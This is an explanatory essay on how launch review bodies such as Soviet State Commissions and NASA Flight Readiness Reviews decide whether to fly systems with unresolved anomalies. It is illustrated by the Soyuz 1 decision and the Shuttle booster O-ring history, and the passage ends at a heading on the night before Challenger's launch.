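# How launch commissions decide whether to proceed with untested systems that have unresolved failures

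## What is a launch commission, and what is it asked to decide?

A launch commission is a group that reviews whether a new rocket, spacecraft, weapon or other untested system is ready, and then decides, or advises someone who decides, whether to proceed. The term covers the State Commissions of the Soviet Union, NASA's Flight Readiness Reviews, the boards that approve weapons for military service, and the committees that approve the release of AI models at the companies developing them. These bodies differ in name and legal standing. The test record they review is almost never perfect. The decision is hard when a failure remains unexplained or unrepaired, the launch date is close, and some of the testing staff (the people who run the tests and report the results, not the designers and managers responsible for the system) think the launch should wait.

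### From a test result to a decision

Long before a launch commission meets, engineers run tests, and some results depart from what the design predicts or what the requirements allow. Each such result is an anomaly, but it need not be a breakdown. For example, a pump that runs hotter than calculated is an anomaly even if it pumps perfectly well.

Suppose a valve in a spacecraft's propellant line is allowed to leak no more than a trace, and it exceeds that limit in two of ten tests. If engineers trace both leaks to a bad fitting on the test stand, the valve was not at fault and they can close the anomaly. If they find a poor seal, they can replace it and test again, though this takes longer than people tend to expect. If the new seal made no difference and the valve still leaks one time in five, ten more tests would all come out clean about 11 per cent of the time. That chance falls below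 5 per cent only with fourteen or more tests.

The owners of the valve may instead ask for a waiver, which is signed permission to proceed even though the valve does not meet its requirement. NASA's *Waiver Process* slides define a waiver as "a written authorization allowing relief from a requirement". The waiver does not change the valve itself. NASA wants the next level of management to know about a waiver because, as its *Waiver FAQs* explains, someone higher up may have relied on the requirement, and the people waiving it may not know that. For example, whoever calculated the fire risk in the next compartment may have assumed that the valve does not leak.

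An anomaly is an unresolved failure if, when the commission meets, nobody knows its cause or nobody has shown that the repair works.

Flying with a known anomaly requires a flight rationale, the written argument that the flight is acceptable anyway. For the valve, the rationale might be that the worse of the two leaks lost a kilogram of propellant a day, the flight lasts five days, the tanks hold forty kilograms to spare, and a second valve upstream can shut the line. This assumes that the worst leak seen so far is the worst possible, and there is no basis for that while the cause is unknown. Relying on the second valve has the same weakness. If each valve leaks one time in five, the chance that both leak is one in twenty-five only if their failures are independent, and they are not independent if both valves have the same bad seal.

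When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Two leaks in ten tests are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with a true leak rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. With these results, the launch cannot proceed if the owners must show that the valve is safe, but it may proceed if the doubters must show that the valve is unsafe, since eight tests went well and nobody can prove that a leak in flight would do harm. Commissions seldom say which rule they are using, and their members may not agree on it.

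At the meeting, the people responsible for each part of the system report on its state, including any unresolved problems. The chair asks each member in turn for a go or no-go. Then either one person or the whole commission decides whether to launch.

### The Soviet State Commission

A State Commission was a temporary body that the Soviet leadership created for the flight tests of one missile or spacecraft. A decree of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers set up the commission for the R-7, the first intercontinental missile and later the launcher of Sputnik. The commission began work well before launch day. In a progress report for the party leadership, Riabikov and Korolev (1957) wrote that it had been preparing the tests since August 1956 and would join some 450 specialists already at the test range between 10 and 15 April.

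*Report of V. M. Riabikov, M. I. Nedelin, K. N. Rudnev* (Riabikov, Nedelin and colleagues, 1957), which told the Central Committee how the first R-7 launch had gone, gives a fair idea of who sat on a launch commission. Its signatories were Vasily Riabikov, the chairman and a senior government official responsible for missile work; Mitrofan Nedelin, a marshal of artillery; Konstantin Rudnev, a deputy minister of the defence industry; and Sergei Korolev, the rocket's chief designer. The commission therefore included the state, the customer, the manufacturer and the designer. Korolev was judging his own rocket, and in a sense so were the others, since each of them answered to the leadership for the programme's success.

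The commission had wide powers at the launch site. It heard the reports, authorised fuelling, set the launch time, and could cancel the launch. Russia still convenes State Commissions, and when one of them cancelled a launch of OneWeb communications satellites from Baikonur, it ordered the crew to take the rocket off the pad and disassemble it, according to Glavkosmos, the Russian state company that sells launches. But it did so "in accordance with the directives", which indicates that its powers had limits. Higher authorities made the largest decisions. Before the first human spaceflight, representatives of industry, science, the armed forces, the KGB and the designers together sent the Central Committee a memo, now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, asking for permission to put a person on board.

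A commission's vote to fuel was close to a vote to launch, because the decision was hard to reverse after fuelling. Before then, technicians could remove a doubtful part and send it back to the workshop. Many Soviet missiles, and the manoeuvring engines of Soviet spacecraft, burned storable propellants that are poisonous and corrosive. Once these were in the tanks, technicians could not safely open the vehicle, and it had to either fly or go back for draining and overhaul within a limited time.

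Crews can drain and refill rockets that burn kerosene and liquid oxygen, so "irreversible" is too strong a word for fueling them. After a malfunction in May 2021, a State Commission at the Vostochny spaceport reviewed the test results the next day and heard the supervisors' reports. It then cleared the same Soyuz rocket for "the new fueling" and launch, Russian Space News (2021) reported. Commissions do not always vote on fueling and launch together. For the first launch from Vostochny in 2016, the commission gave its approval only after the tanks were full, according to TASS's *Government commission approves first launch from Vostochny spaceport*. In December 2025, a single decision covered both steps, according to Glavkosmos's *State Commission at Vostochny clears Soyuz-2.1b rocket for fueling and launch* (2025).

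It is harder to establish what commission members argued about in the Soviet period than what they were entitled to do, because the programme was secret and much of the detail comes from participants who could write freely only from the late 1980s. One of the most important is Boris Chertok, a deputy to Korolev, whose name was a state secret for most of his career. In *Rockets and People*, Chertok (2011) warns readers that in any memoirs "narrative and thought are inevitably subjective".

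### NASA's Flight Readiness Review

NASA's Flight Readiness Review brings together the teams responsible for the various elements of a mission, according to *Getting to “Yes”* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013), an article in one of the agency's magazines. The most detailed written rules for this procedure are in NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2021), which applies when private companies fly astronauts to the International Space Station.

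The process begins several months before launch. The company asserts that its vehicle is ready, and NASA's offices check the evidence and sign statements for the parts they are responsible for. The space station programme normally holds its review first, followed by the crew programme, and the managers then take a joint recommendation to an agency-level review. Each review considers only the work, requirements and issues that the previous one left open. This keeps the last meeting manageable, but it also means that the most senior people get a summary and are unlikely to hear about an anomaly that a lower board closed too early.

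NASA's associate administrator for space operations chairs the agency-level board. Its ten members include the managers of the two programmes, a manager from the company, the agency's chief engineer, its chief medical and safety officers and the directors of three NASA centres. As on the State Commission, the system's owner is represented on the board. At the end of the meeting, the chair polls everyone. NASA expects members to speak for their own areas and to comment on others, checking that the meeting has explored the relevant facts and reached a logical conclusion. The poll is advisory, and the chair must "consider" it before making the decision. However, members also sign the Certification of Flight Readiness, which is complete only with every signature. A member who disagrees can support the decision anyway or raise a formal dissent.

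Far more people can vote than sit on the board. SpacePolicyOnline's *It's "Go" for Demo-2 Launch on May 27* reports that at the 2020 review for Demo-2, SpaceX's first flight with astronauts, the offices with a vote included those managing the space station's cargo and engineering contracts. Many "go" votes are therefore less reassuring than they sound, because most voters know only their own part of the mission and have to rely on others to judge a problem such as a suspect valve.

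A "go" at this stage is also conditional. NASA distinguishes standard open work, which is known in advance and must wait for a planned event, such as loading late cargo, from non-standard open work, which falls outside the normal process, such as finding the cause of a leak. Non-standard work that will still be open at the agency review needs a written exception stating the risk and an expected completion date. NASA must resolve every exception before flight, either by finishing the work or by having the chair approve the risk of flying without it. In the second case, the item counts as closed even though nobody has repaired anything. Each exception applies to only one mission unless managers decide otherwise case by case, so the same anomaly on the next flight should need a new exception.

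Some work is routinely still open at the time of the vote. NASA completed the review for Artemis II, its first crewed flight to the Moon in half a century, on 12 March 2026 and polled "go" for a launch attempt on 1 April "pending close out of remaining open work" (*Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch*, NASA, 2026). NASASpaceflight (2020) reported that before Demo-2, SpaceX fired the rocket's engines on the pad the day the two-day readiness review ended, and the data went to a later meeting, the Launch Readiness Review. At that meeting, SpaceX and NASA managers jointly decide whether to proceed to launch.

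The schedule is tighter for launches that NASA buys for its satellites and probes. NASA schedules the Flight Readiness Review for about three days before launch and the Launch Readiness Review for at least one day before. Under its policy directive *NPD 8610.24C*, officials sign the certificate at the end of the Launch Readiness Review and hold a last poll about five minutes before launch.

During the countdown, the questions are much narrower. Teams compare readings with launch commit criteria, which are limits that managers set in advance, along with the response to each violation. This is a sensible way to handle wind or tank pressure with minutes to go, but the countdown is a very poor time to reopen a flight rationale.

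### Three questions inside one vote

When a launch commission says "go," it answers three questions at once: whether anyone understands the anomaly, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and who has the right to accept it. Much of the trouble in launch decisions comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

Engineers may know exactly why the valve leaks, because the seal is too soft for the pressure, and that knowledge may be the best reason not to fly it. An unexplained leak may be acceptable on an uncrewed test flight if the worst outcome is the loss of a cheap satellite. Some risk remains in either case. In *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (Stahl, 2026), the former mission operations director Paul Sean Hill says that NASA weighs the dangers of a mission and decides how much to do about each, rather than sorting missions into safe and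 unsafe. Weighing a danger requires some idea of its size, so an unresolved failure makes it harder to judge whether the risk is acceptable, as well as whether the fault is understood. A manager who accepts the risk of the unexplained leak is accepting a risk somewhere between 3 and 56 per cent, and may well be thinking of the lower end.

The third question concerns authority. *NPR 8000.4C*, NASA's rules on risk management, requires formal processes for accepting risk and for accountability. For mission assurance requirements, NASA names an Approving Authority, the person or organisation that oversees a requirement and may grant relief from it. The safety chief holds that role and delegates much of it, but keeps some subjects, such as orbital debris. The right signature establishes who is accountable for the valve, but it provides no new information about the seal.

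The statements that NASA officials sign before a crewed flight distinguish fairly clearly between technical judgment, the programme's acceptance of risk, and authorization to fly. The director of the Johnson Space Center attests that the residual risk is properly described and that the technical authorities (engineering, safety and medical specialists who report outside the programme's chain of command) judge it reasonable, "in support of the Program’s risk acceptance decision". The associate administrator then authorizes the flight by signing the statement "I authorize NASA Crew to fly".

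These forms put the burden of proof on the company. If its vehicle fails to meet the requirements, NASA will not certify the flight. In practice, NASA grants waivers and exceptions to that rule, and it is deliberately moving further from it. In guidance on safety and mission success, NASA (2025) describes a shift from compliance with prescribed requirements towards an "objectives-driven, risk-informed, and case-assured approach", in which a project has more freedom over its requirements and must argue from evidence that the risk is acceptable. Reviewers can check compliance against a list, but they need time and a willingness to look for flaws when they assess an argument.

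### Where the pressure comes from

Delay does more harm when a launch is tied to a date. Some dates are set by orbital mechanics. A launch site passes through the plane of the space station's orbit about once every 23 hours and 36 minutes, so a crew that misses its launch time has to wait for another opportunity, and the commission can work out the consequences of that wait. Other dates, such as anniversaries, contract deadlines and party congresses, are chosen by people and could be changed, although the people at the meeting often treat them as equally fixed.

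A rival makes the consequences of delay uncertain. Commission members have to guess when the rival will fly, usually from poor information, and fear tends to influence their guesses. The Soviet Union began several crewed lunar programmes to upstage the American Apollo landings, according to the thesis *The Missile Design Bureaux and Soviet Manned Space Policy*.

Political superiors can put pressure on the members personally. A minister or party leader can replace a chairman or cut off a design bureau's money, so someone who says no may suffer for it even if the launch would have failed. According to the same thesis, a handful of top party leaders effectively controlled the crewed programme throughout the 1960s and used it for political ends at home and abroad.

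Deadlines, pressure from superiors and competition with rivals often arrive together. NASA's *Challenge to Apollo* recounts that in 1965 Leonid Smirnov, the official in charge of the Soviet military industry, gave the designers of a flight around the Moon one week to produce a manufacturing schedule for its launcher and a month to submit a flight-test programme. Smirnov set these deadlines under pressure from American competition.

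Superiors can also use their orders to protect the tests. The Soviet decree on the first satellites, now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, set the launches for the beginning of the International Geophysical Year in 1957, "but not before receiving favorable results" from one or two flights of the R-7. If the R-7 had not produced those results by then, the commission could cite the decree to justify a delay.

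## Why was a man launched on Soyuz 1 after three failed test flights?

On 23 April 1967, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov alone in Soyuz 1, the first Soyuz spacecraft to carry a crew. He died the next morning when his parachutes failed and the capsule hit the ground at about 40 metres a second. In the five months before the launch, engineers had tried three times to fly a Soyuz without a crew, and the State Commission that cleared Komarov for launch knew that all three attempts had failed.

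Soyuz 2 was to launch with three cosmonauts a day after Komarov's Soyuz 1 and dock with it. Two of the three would then cross to Komarov's ship in spacesuits, as cosmonauts might have to do on a Moon landing. The Soviet Union had never docked two spacecraft. Sergei Korolev, who had led the crewed programme from the start, had died in 1966, and his deputy Vasily Mishin had taken over the design bureau. The historian Asif Siddiqi, who reconstructs the mission in The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, considers Mishin a brilliant engineer but a poor manager.

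### Three attempts without a crew

The first ship, launched on 28 November 1966 under the cover name Kosmos-133, lost the propellant for its main attitude thrusters almost as soon as it separated from the rocket, and began to roll twice a minute. Designers had earlier turned some thrusters round to keep their exhaust off the solar panels, which required a matching change to the control unit. An assembly technician later said that this ship was not configured properly, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *From bad to worse*, part of Anatoly Zak's history of the programme. RussianSpaceWeb's *Kosmos-133* explains that engineers had also misread "clockwise" and "counterclockwise" when they installed the backup engine. A simple compressed-gas test, routine on the older Vostok spacecraft, would have exposed the mistake, but nobody ran one. After several failed attempts to land, the ship entered the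 atmosphere and vanished from radar. Officials suspected that it had self-destructed, as it was designed to do if it was going to land outside Soviet territory.

The second ship never left the ground. On 14 December, a faulty oxygen valve made its rocket shut down at ignition, and the launch crew went back to the pad to make the rocket safe. Its gyroscopes were still spinning, and they hold their direction relative to the stars while the Earth turns. After about 27 minutes, the Earth had turned nearly seven degrees, and the sensors registered this as the rocket tipping over. That triggered the escape system, although the ship carried no crew. The charges that freed the capsule set fire to coolant spilling from the severed pipes. Three men died, and the explosions wrecked the pad.

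A test on 11 December, three days earlier, had shown part of this danger. When engineers fired the escape system at another range, the coolant spilled and the section left behind caught fire. The fire stayed small because the tanks were empty and the pumps were off. RussianSpaceWeb reports that the engineers thought the system was very unlikely to fire on the pad and that the launch date left no time for further analysis.

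The third ship, Kosmos-140, flew on 7 February 1967 and came closest to success. Its star sensor malfunctioned, it used up about half its attitude-control propellant in one exercise, and it twice failed to keep its solar panels facing the Sun. It landed on the frozen Aral Sea, 510 kilometres short of its target, melted the ice and sank, although the capsule should have floated. After a helicopter hauled it out, engineers found a hole burned through the base, measuring 30 by 100 millimetres in one account and 250 by 350 in the diary of Nikolai Kamanin, the air force general in charge of cosmonaut training. RussianSpaceWeb's *Kosmos-140* concludes that the loss of air would certainly have killed a crew without spacesuits, and Komarov was to fly without one, in a light woollen suit.

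Engineers made repairs after each failure. They added checks on the thrusters, including the gas test they had skipped, and blocked emergency commands until the rocket had left the pad. They also fitted the coolant lines with self-closing valves and fireproof insulation, but planned to replace the flammable coolant only from the eighth ship onwards. Komarov's ship, Soyuz 1, was the fourth. The leak in Kosmos-140 probably began at a hole that had been drilled in the heat shield for a temperature probe and closed with a glued plug. Searchers never found the main part of the shield, so this cause was not confirmed. Engineers stopped drilling the hole, reduced the mechanical load on the shield and covered weak places on the capsule's sides with a protective material. No spacecraft with these changes had yet returned from orbit.

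### Another automatic flight, or a crew

Two of Mishin's deputies, Konstantin Bushuev and Yakov Tregub, led the analysis of what to do next. Mishin asked the people responsible for each system whether it was ready for a crewed flight, and most recommended going straight to one.

Every failure had an explanation, usually bad assembly or bad procedure, which seemed fixable without redesigning the ship. A pilot could also have dealt with some of the problems. Mishin believed that a cosmonaut would have brought Kosmos-133 home. When the third ship lost its orientation, Yuri Gagarin, the first man in space and Komarov's backup, pointed out to Mishin's deputy Boris Chertok that someone on board could have corrected it by hand, and Chertok agreed. Mishin also thought that docking would be much easier with crews, although the developers of the automatic rendezvous system disagreed.

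The case for another automatic flight was that both ships that reached orbit had failed during their return to Earth, and a pilot could do nothing about a hole in the heat shield. The explanations for the failures were also less reassuring taken together, because the three attempts had failed in different ways and the engineers had understood each failure only afterwards. Fixing those faults gave little indication of how many others remained.

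Ivan Prudnikov, a department chief in Mishin's bureau, objected that the improved heat shield had not been tested enough, though most of his colleagues trusted it. The Space Review lists him among the most senior dissenters, while RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-1 flight planning* calls him "apparently" the only one. *Soyuz-1 flight planning* also dates the decisive meeting "probably" to 14 February, three days after the sunken capsule was recovered. Siddiqi describes discussions running into March, which fits better with Prudnikov's objection because engineers had already improved the shield when he made it.

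On 16 February, the State Commission met to hear the findings on Kosmos-140. Opinion overwhelmingly favored a crewed launch in early April, provided the repairs were finished in time and the crews completed their training. Neither condition required a test flight of the repairs. In December, Komarov and Gagarin had informally agreed to crewed missions once the third ship had flown successfully. Komarov had said that the descent control system was the only component still untested. The third ship then failed to make a controlled descent, but the plan for a crewed flight went ahead.

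Siddiqi calls it a "basic and cardinal rule" of the period that at least one automatic flight had to succeed completely before a person flew. The rule was perhaps less firm than this suggests, since Siddiqi also writes that Korolev launched Voskhod 2, the first spacewalk flight, without a fully successful test mission. Mishin's engineers had therefore seen the programme take this kind of risk without disaster, though with a much simpler spacecraft.

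The decision then went up to Leonid Smirnov, the chairman of the government's Military-Industrial Commission, who asked on 25 March whether the equipment would work smoothly. Kamanin replied that "we have full confidence that the flight will be successful". He acknowledged that some cosmonauts had earlier had doubts, and said that Mishin had repeatedly vouched for the reinforced base of the ship. "We believe Mishin," he added. Kamanin was passing on Mishin's confidence and had no separate grounds for his own.

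### The meeting of 14 April

The State Commission, chaired by Major-General Kerim Kerimov, met at the launch site on the evening of 14 April to review both spacecraft. RussianSpaceWeb's *Preparing Soyuz-1 mission*, which relies heavily on Mishin's diary, gives 29 open issues for Komarov's ship, in telemetry, communications and attitude control, and 20 for the second ship, in the spacesuits and telemetry. The Space Review reports that technical heads told the same meeting of at least 101 anomalies in the two ships. Colonel Anatoly Kirillov, who commanded the launch personnel, spoke of hundreds of issues found in testing.

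The figures may differ because they count different things. The 49 items were probably those still open that evening, the 101 may include anomalies already resolved, and Kirillov may have been counting everything his people had recorded since the ships arrived. This is a guess, since none of the sources explains its count. A large number also doesn't prove much on its own, because a list of known faults can shrink while a dangerous one remains undiscovered. Mishin had noted 194 technical issues on the first pair of ships nine days before the November launch, but the fault that ruined Kosmos-133 was an assembly mistake that nobody had noticed.

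Kirillov concluded from his list that the vehicles were still "undercooked". He had reason to be careful, because he had directed the December launch attempt and sent his men back to the pad, and one of the dead was a major from his own unit. Mishin lost his temper and told Kirillov that he "would teach him how to work". Kirillov complained afterwards to Chertok that he was not a boy to be lectured. He said he had as much interest in the launch succeeding as Mishin did, but if anything went wrong, Mishin "can hide behind his academic rank", whereas he himself would lose his career.

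The commission cleared both ships for fuelling at that meeting. For Soviet spacecraft of the time, clearance to fuel was close to a decision to launch. Crews began fuelling Komarov's ship within about a day and a half.

Three weeks after assuring Smirnov of his full confidence, Kamanin wrote in his diary on 15 April that he was not fully confident the flight would succeed, but that there were "no sufficiently weighty grounds to object to the launch". He noted that the ships had passed hundreds of tests, and wondered whether he lacked confidence only because Korolev's optimism was absent. Kamanin treated his doubt as something he had to justify before he could voice it, and general unease about a spacecraft with three failures behind it did not count because he could not identify the part that would break.

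When the commission reconvened on 20 April, every official confirmed that his system was ready. Kirillov reported again on the testing and, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Final decision to launch Soyuz-1*, expressed no reservations. Two days later at the pad, he and others assured the cosmonauts that they could rely on the hardware. The surviving accounts do not establish why he did not object again. His people may have cleared the faults in the meantime, or he may have concluded, with the ship fuelled and Mishin's earlier answer in mind, that a second objection would achieve nothing.

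The meeting was unlikely to reopen the question. Five of the programme's most senior figures, including Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, had landed at the launch site only two hours before it began. They came because Mishin and Kerimov had complained about poor attendance and Dmitry Ustinov, the party secretary who oversaw the space programme, had pressed them to attend. The last meeting, on the night of 22 April, took 45 minutes.

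### How much of the pressure came from above?

An automatic test flight would have impressed few people. No Soviet cosmonaut had flown since March 1965, and in that time NASA had flown ten crewed Gemini missions, with rendezvous, dockings and spacewalks. May Day was near, and the fiftieth anniversary of the Revolution fell in November. NASA's *Challenge to Apollo* explains that Soviet enterprises were expected to present the party with a "gift" on major anniversaries. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, was also due at a conference of communist parties in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, where a docking in orbit would have been welcome news.

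Siddiqi writes that Brezhnev and Ustinov clearly pressed for the flight. According to at least one Russian source, Ustinov personally pushed Mishin to launch on the eve of the conference. But Mishin told an interviewer in 1990 that bureaucrats had always shouted at his engineers to hurry, and that the deadlines had nothing to do with any errors by his deputies. He said no supervisor would have approved the flight without being certain of his own system. Mishin had run the programme and had an interest in defending its decisions. Still, his answer is hard to reconcile with a later claim that he had categorically refused to launch, which Siddiqi considers unlikely.

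Mishin's diary for 14 April suggests that the politicians cared about more than launching on time. RussianSpaceWeb reports that Ustinov telephoned that day with worries of his own and asked Mishin to call Brezhnev, whose personal approval Mishin then apparently sought. Ustinov had little reason to share his worries with the chief designer if he cared only about the schedule.

The cosmonauts were impatient too. According to Mishin's notes, Komarov pressed him on 17 January to move to crewed flights as soon as possible, and Chertok heard much the same from Gagarin. Cosmonauts were then competing with automatic spacecraft for a place in the programme, and Kamanin was pleased when the automatic ships had problems because this strengthened the case for having a pilot on board. Another uncrewed flight would have delayed the cosmonauts and perhaps weakened that case.

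In November 1966, before any Soyuz had flown, planners were aiming for a crewed launch on 26 December. The target moved to the end of January, then to March, then to 12 April, the anniversary of Gagarin's flight, and the launch took place on 23 April. The planners let the anniversary pass when the hardware was late, so political pressure did not fix the date absolutely. After Kosmos-140, they were willing to wait a few weeks to finish work already in the plan, but they did not add another test flight. On this evidence, political pressure probably worked less through direct orders than through a shared assumption that the next Soyuz had to carry a crew.

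### The flight and its legends

Komarov's ship had problems from the first orbit. The left solar panel had not opened, so the ship had only about half the current it needed. The star sensor had fogged over, and thruster exhaust disturbed the backup ion sensors.

Four days before launch, Mishin had listed the conditions that would stop Soyuz 2 from launching, including a failure of the first ship's solar panels. The commission followed his list and cancelled the launch. Two of the waiting cosmonauts, Aleksei Eliseev and Yevgeny Khrunov, were bitterly disappointed and blamed the commission for "excessive caution and indecisiveness".

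On Komarov's first attempt to return, the ion sensors lost their reference and the control system blocked the engine from firing. He then pointed the ship by hand, using a procedure he had never trained for, and fired the engine successfully two orbits later. The engineers who had argued that a pilot could handle attitude-control trouble were right.

Komarov's death produced stories that still circulate. In the best known, American listening posts in Turkey record him screaming with rage at the people who sent him up. Another describes a tearful farewell from the Soviet premier. Siddiqi and his colleague Slava Gerovitch found recordings of Komarov's conversations with the ground in a Moscow archive, and Gerovitch transcribed them. In the recordings, according to The Space Review, Komarov reports an accurate engine burn, says that he feels excellent and thanks everyone, and the signal breaks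 up as he reports the separation of the ship's modules. The recordings do not include everything he said to distant tracking stations. It is also doubtful that anyone could have heard him during the final fall, because the antennas he needed were in the lines of the main parachute, which never came out, and nobody was in range of the weaker antenna on the hatch.

According to one story, Ustinov threatened to strip Komarov of his medals and rank unless he flew. RussianSpaceWeb finds this difficult to corroborate, and Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* cites Komarov's own impatience as evidence against it. But he could have wanted a crewed flight in January and had doubts by April.

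The same caution applies to a memo listing 203 faults, which Gagarin and a group of engineers supposedly tried to get to Brezhnev through a friend in the KGB. The memo is not part of Siddiqi's reconstruction, which draws on the diaries of Mishin and Kamanin. The number is plausible, since Kirillov spoke of hundreds of issues in front of the whole commission, but that also means the list would have told the commission little new. The legend implies that the people in charge did not know about the problems, which makes their decision seem easier to understand than it was.

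### The parachute that nobody questioned

Nobody at these meetings is known to have worried about the parachutes. On 14 April, the parachutes' chief designer, Fyodor Tkachev, reported that both the main and the backup were "ready for tests", by which he apparently meant the flight itself.

The main parachute was tightly packed in a container inside the capsule. At an altitude of about 9.5 kilometres, the container's lid flew off and a small drogue parachute came out to slow the descent. After 17 seconds, the drogue was supposed to pull out the main parachute, which would release the drogue once the main parachute had filled with air. According to the official inquiry, the pressure inside the open container had dropped to match the thin air outside, while the cabin around it was still at sea-level pressure. The difference pushed the container's walls inwards, and they gripped the main parachute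 too tightly for the drogue to pull it out. Because the main parachute never filled, the drogue stayed attached. The backup parachute needed the drogue to be gone, so it tangled when it opened underneath.

The test flights had not revealed the defect. The first capsule blew up before it could use its parachutes, and the second never reached space. The third came down safely under its parachute because the hole in its base had let the cabin air out, leaving no pressure difference to squeeze the parachute container. When engineers repaired the heat shield, they restored the pressure difference that would jam the parachute.

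The same parachute system had passed at least four drop tests, which the investigators attributed to "probability". This is possible, since a container that jammed half the time would still pass four drops in a row one time in sixteen. Chertok later published a different explanation, that factory workers had baked the capsules' heat protection without the proper covers on the parachute containers, which left the inner walls rough and sticky. Workers at the factory denied it. Mishin believed for years that someone had packed the parachute badly.

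Soyuz 2 had the same fault, whether the official explanation or Chertok's is correct. The Space Review concludes that all four men would most certainly have died on their return if Komarov's ship had worked in orbit and the second crew had followed him. They probably would have, although the four clean drop tests suggest that the container did not jam every time. The failure of a solar panel to open on Komarov's ship therefore probably saved the three men of the second crew.

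The anomalies the commission reviewed mattered, but they did not kill Komarov. Attitude control had failed on Kosmos-140, was listed as an open issue on 14 April, and failed again on Soyuz 1, nearly stranding him in orbit. The inquiry found no link between these failures and the jammed parachute that killed him. Even if the commission had resolved every listed issue before launching him, he would probably have died.

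The heat shield that Prudnikov doubted appears to have held, because the official explanation of the crash requires a cabin full of air. But an automatic flight to test the shield could also have tested the parachute under the right conditions, possibly for the first time. That flight might have failed before the parachute opened. Komarov pointed Soyuz 1 by hand, and without him it might have ended like Kosmos-133. It is unclear whether a fourth failure would have stopped a commission that had accepted three.

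After the accident, engineers made the parachute container larger and conical, polished its walls, and added a separate way to release the drogue. Two more parachutes failed in tests before Tkachev lost his job in 1968. The programme also returned to automatic flights, including the docking of Kosmos-212 and 213 in 1968, before launching another cosmonaut in a Soyuz.

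## How did NASA's reviews come to clear Challenger and Columbia?

The fault that killed Komarov was not on the long list of faults that the State Commission had when it cleared him to fly. But in January 1986, engineers named the part that worried them, explained why cold weather made it more dangerous, and recommended that NASA postpone the launch of the Space Shuttle Challenger. The Shuttle took off about 15 hours later. A seal in one of its booster rockets failed, and the Shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven crew members. The officials with final authority over the launch had not heard about the engineers' recommendation.

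NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, and seven more astronauts on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank during launch and broken a hole in the left wing, and hot gas entered through it when the Shuttle returned to Earth. NASA had known for years that booster seals burned and foam fell off, but its Flight Readiness Reviews had repeatedly cleared Shuttles to fly.

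### A seal that was not supposed to burn

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built each of the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters from four steel segments. Crews stacked the segments at the launch site, forming three "field joints" in each booster. Two rubber O-rings ran around each joint to keep the burning gas in, and putty shielded them from the heat. At ignition, the rising pressure was meant to push the primary O-ring into the gap between the metal parts and seal it. If that ring failed, the secondary O-ring behind it was meant to do the same.

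The Rogers Commission (1986), which investigated the Challenger accident, traced the trouble to 1977. That year, engineers filled a booster case with water under pressure and found that the joint opened slightly instead of closing as designed. The wider gap could keep the secondary O-ring from touching the metal when it was needed to seal the joint. Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". His branch chief signed two memos repeating the objection, and investigators found no reply to either.

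The seal had to work quickly. Thiokol's engineers estimated that the secondary O-ring would take over if the primary failed within about 170 milliseconds of ignition. After that the chance fell, and beyond 330 milliseconds it was slight. Thiokol found in early 1985 that cold made the rubber stiff and slow. Its engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates, then pulled the plates apart at about the speed of an opening joint. At 100°F, the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C), it had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes.

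### How the damage became acceptable

Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. The second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with an O-ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches. This was plainly an anomaly, but nobody reported it at the top-level Flight Readiness Review for the next flight.

A year later, Marshall's managers accepted that they could not count on the secondary O-ring. They reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required such systems to survive a single failure, so the joint needed a waiver, which senior managers approved in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. But managers at Marshall and Thiokol thought the secondary O-ring would fail to seal only if the parts of the joint fit together unusually badly, so for the next three years they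 kept treating it as a backup and giving it as a reason to fly.

O-ring damage became more common from February 1984, partly because of a safety test. Crews checked each joint for leaks by pumping air between its two O-rings. They had raised the pressure because the putty could hide a faulty seal at lower pressure, but the higher pressure also made holes in the putty. At ignition, these holes focused jets of hot gas on the O-rings. Field joints had damage on only one of the first nine flights, but on six of the next fifteen in the Presidential Commission's flight-by-flight list.

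To justify flying, the engineers calculated in 1984 that erosion could go at most 0.090 inches deep into an O-ring. An O-ring with 0.095 inches cut away had held pressure in the laboratory. Because of that 5 per cent margin, NASA accepted that the next flight might have some erosion.

Then, in April 1985, a primary O-ring in a nozzle joint, at the lower end of a booster, eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and hot gas also damaged the secondary ring. The calculation had assumed that the primary ring would seal. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which barred further launches until the project had solved the problem or shown why it would not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked him why he had not put the same constraint on the field joints, since a similar calculation supported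 both. Mulloy replied that a weak leak test had missed a faulty nozzle seal, and that the field joints were already getting the stronger test.

Senior officials received much less detail than this. In January 1985, flight 51-C had launched with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far, and black soot got past the primary O-rings in two field joints. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely and that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". An 18-page analysis for an intermediate review was cut to one page for the top-level review, and that page did not mention temperature. That August, managers from Thiokol and Marshall did give headquarters a detailed briefing on erosion. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to continue flying. The Presidential Commission thought this briefing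 alone should have led NASA to fix the joint before the next flight.

By the end of 1985, O-ring erosion was also dropping out of NASA's tracking systems. The booster project did not classify it as an anomaly, so it sent the programme manager no anomaly reports. In December, Marshall's director of engineering wanted long-open problems closed, and Thiokol's Brian Russell wrote a memo recommending that this one be closed, though he and his colleagues were still looking for a repair. When Rogers asked him why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request but that staff had mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. As a result, the launch constraint did not come up in the reviews for Challenger's last flight.

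### The night before the launch

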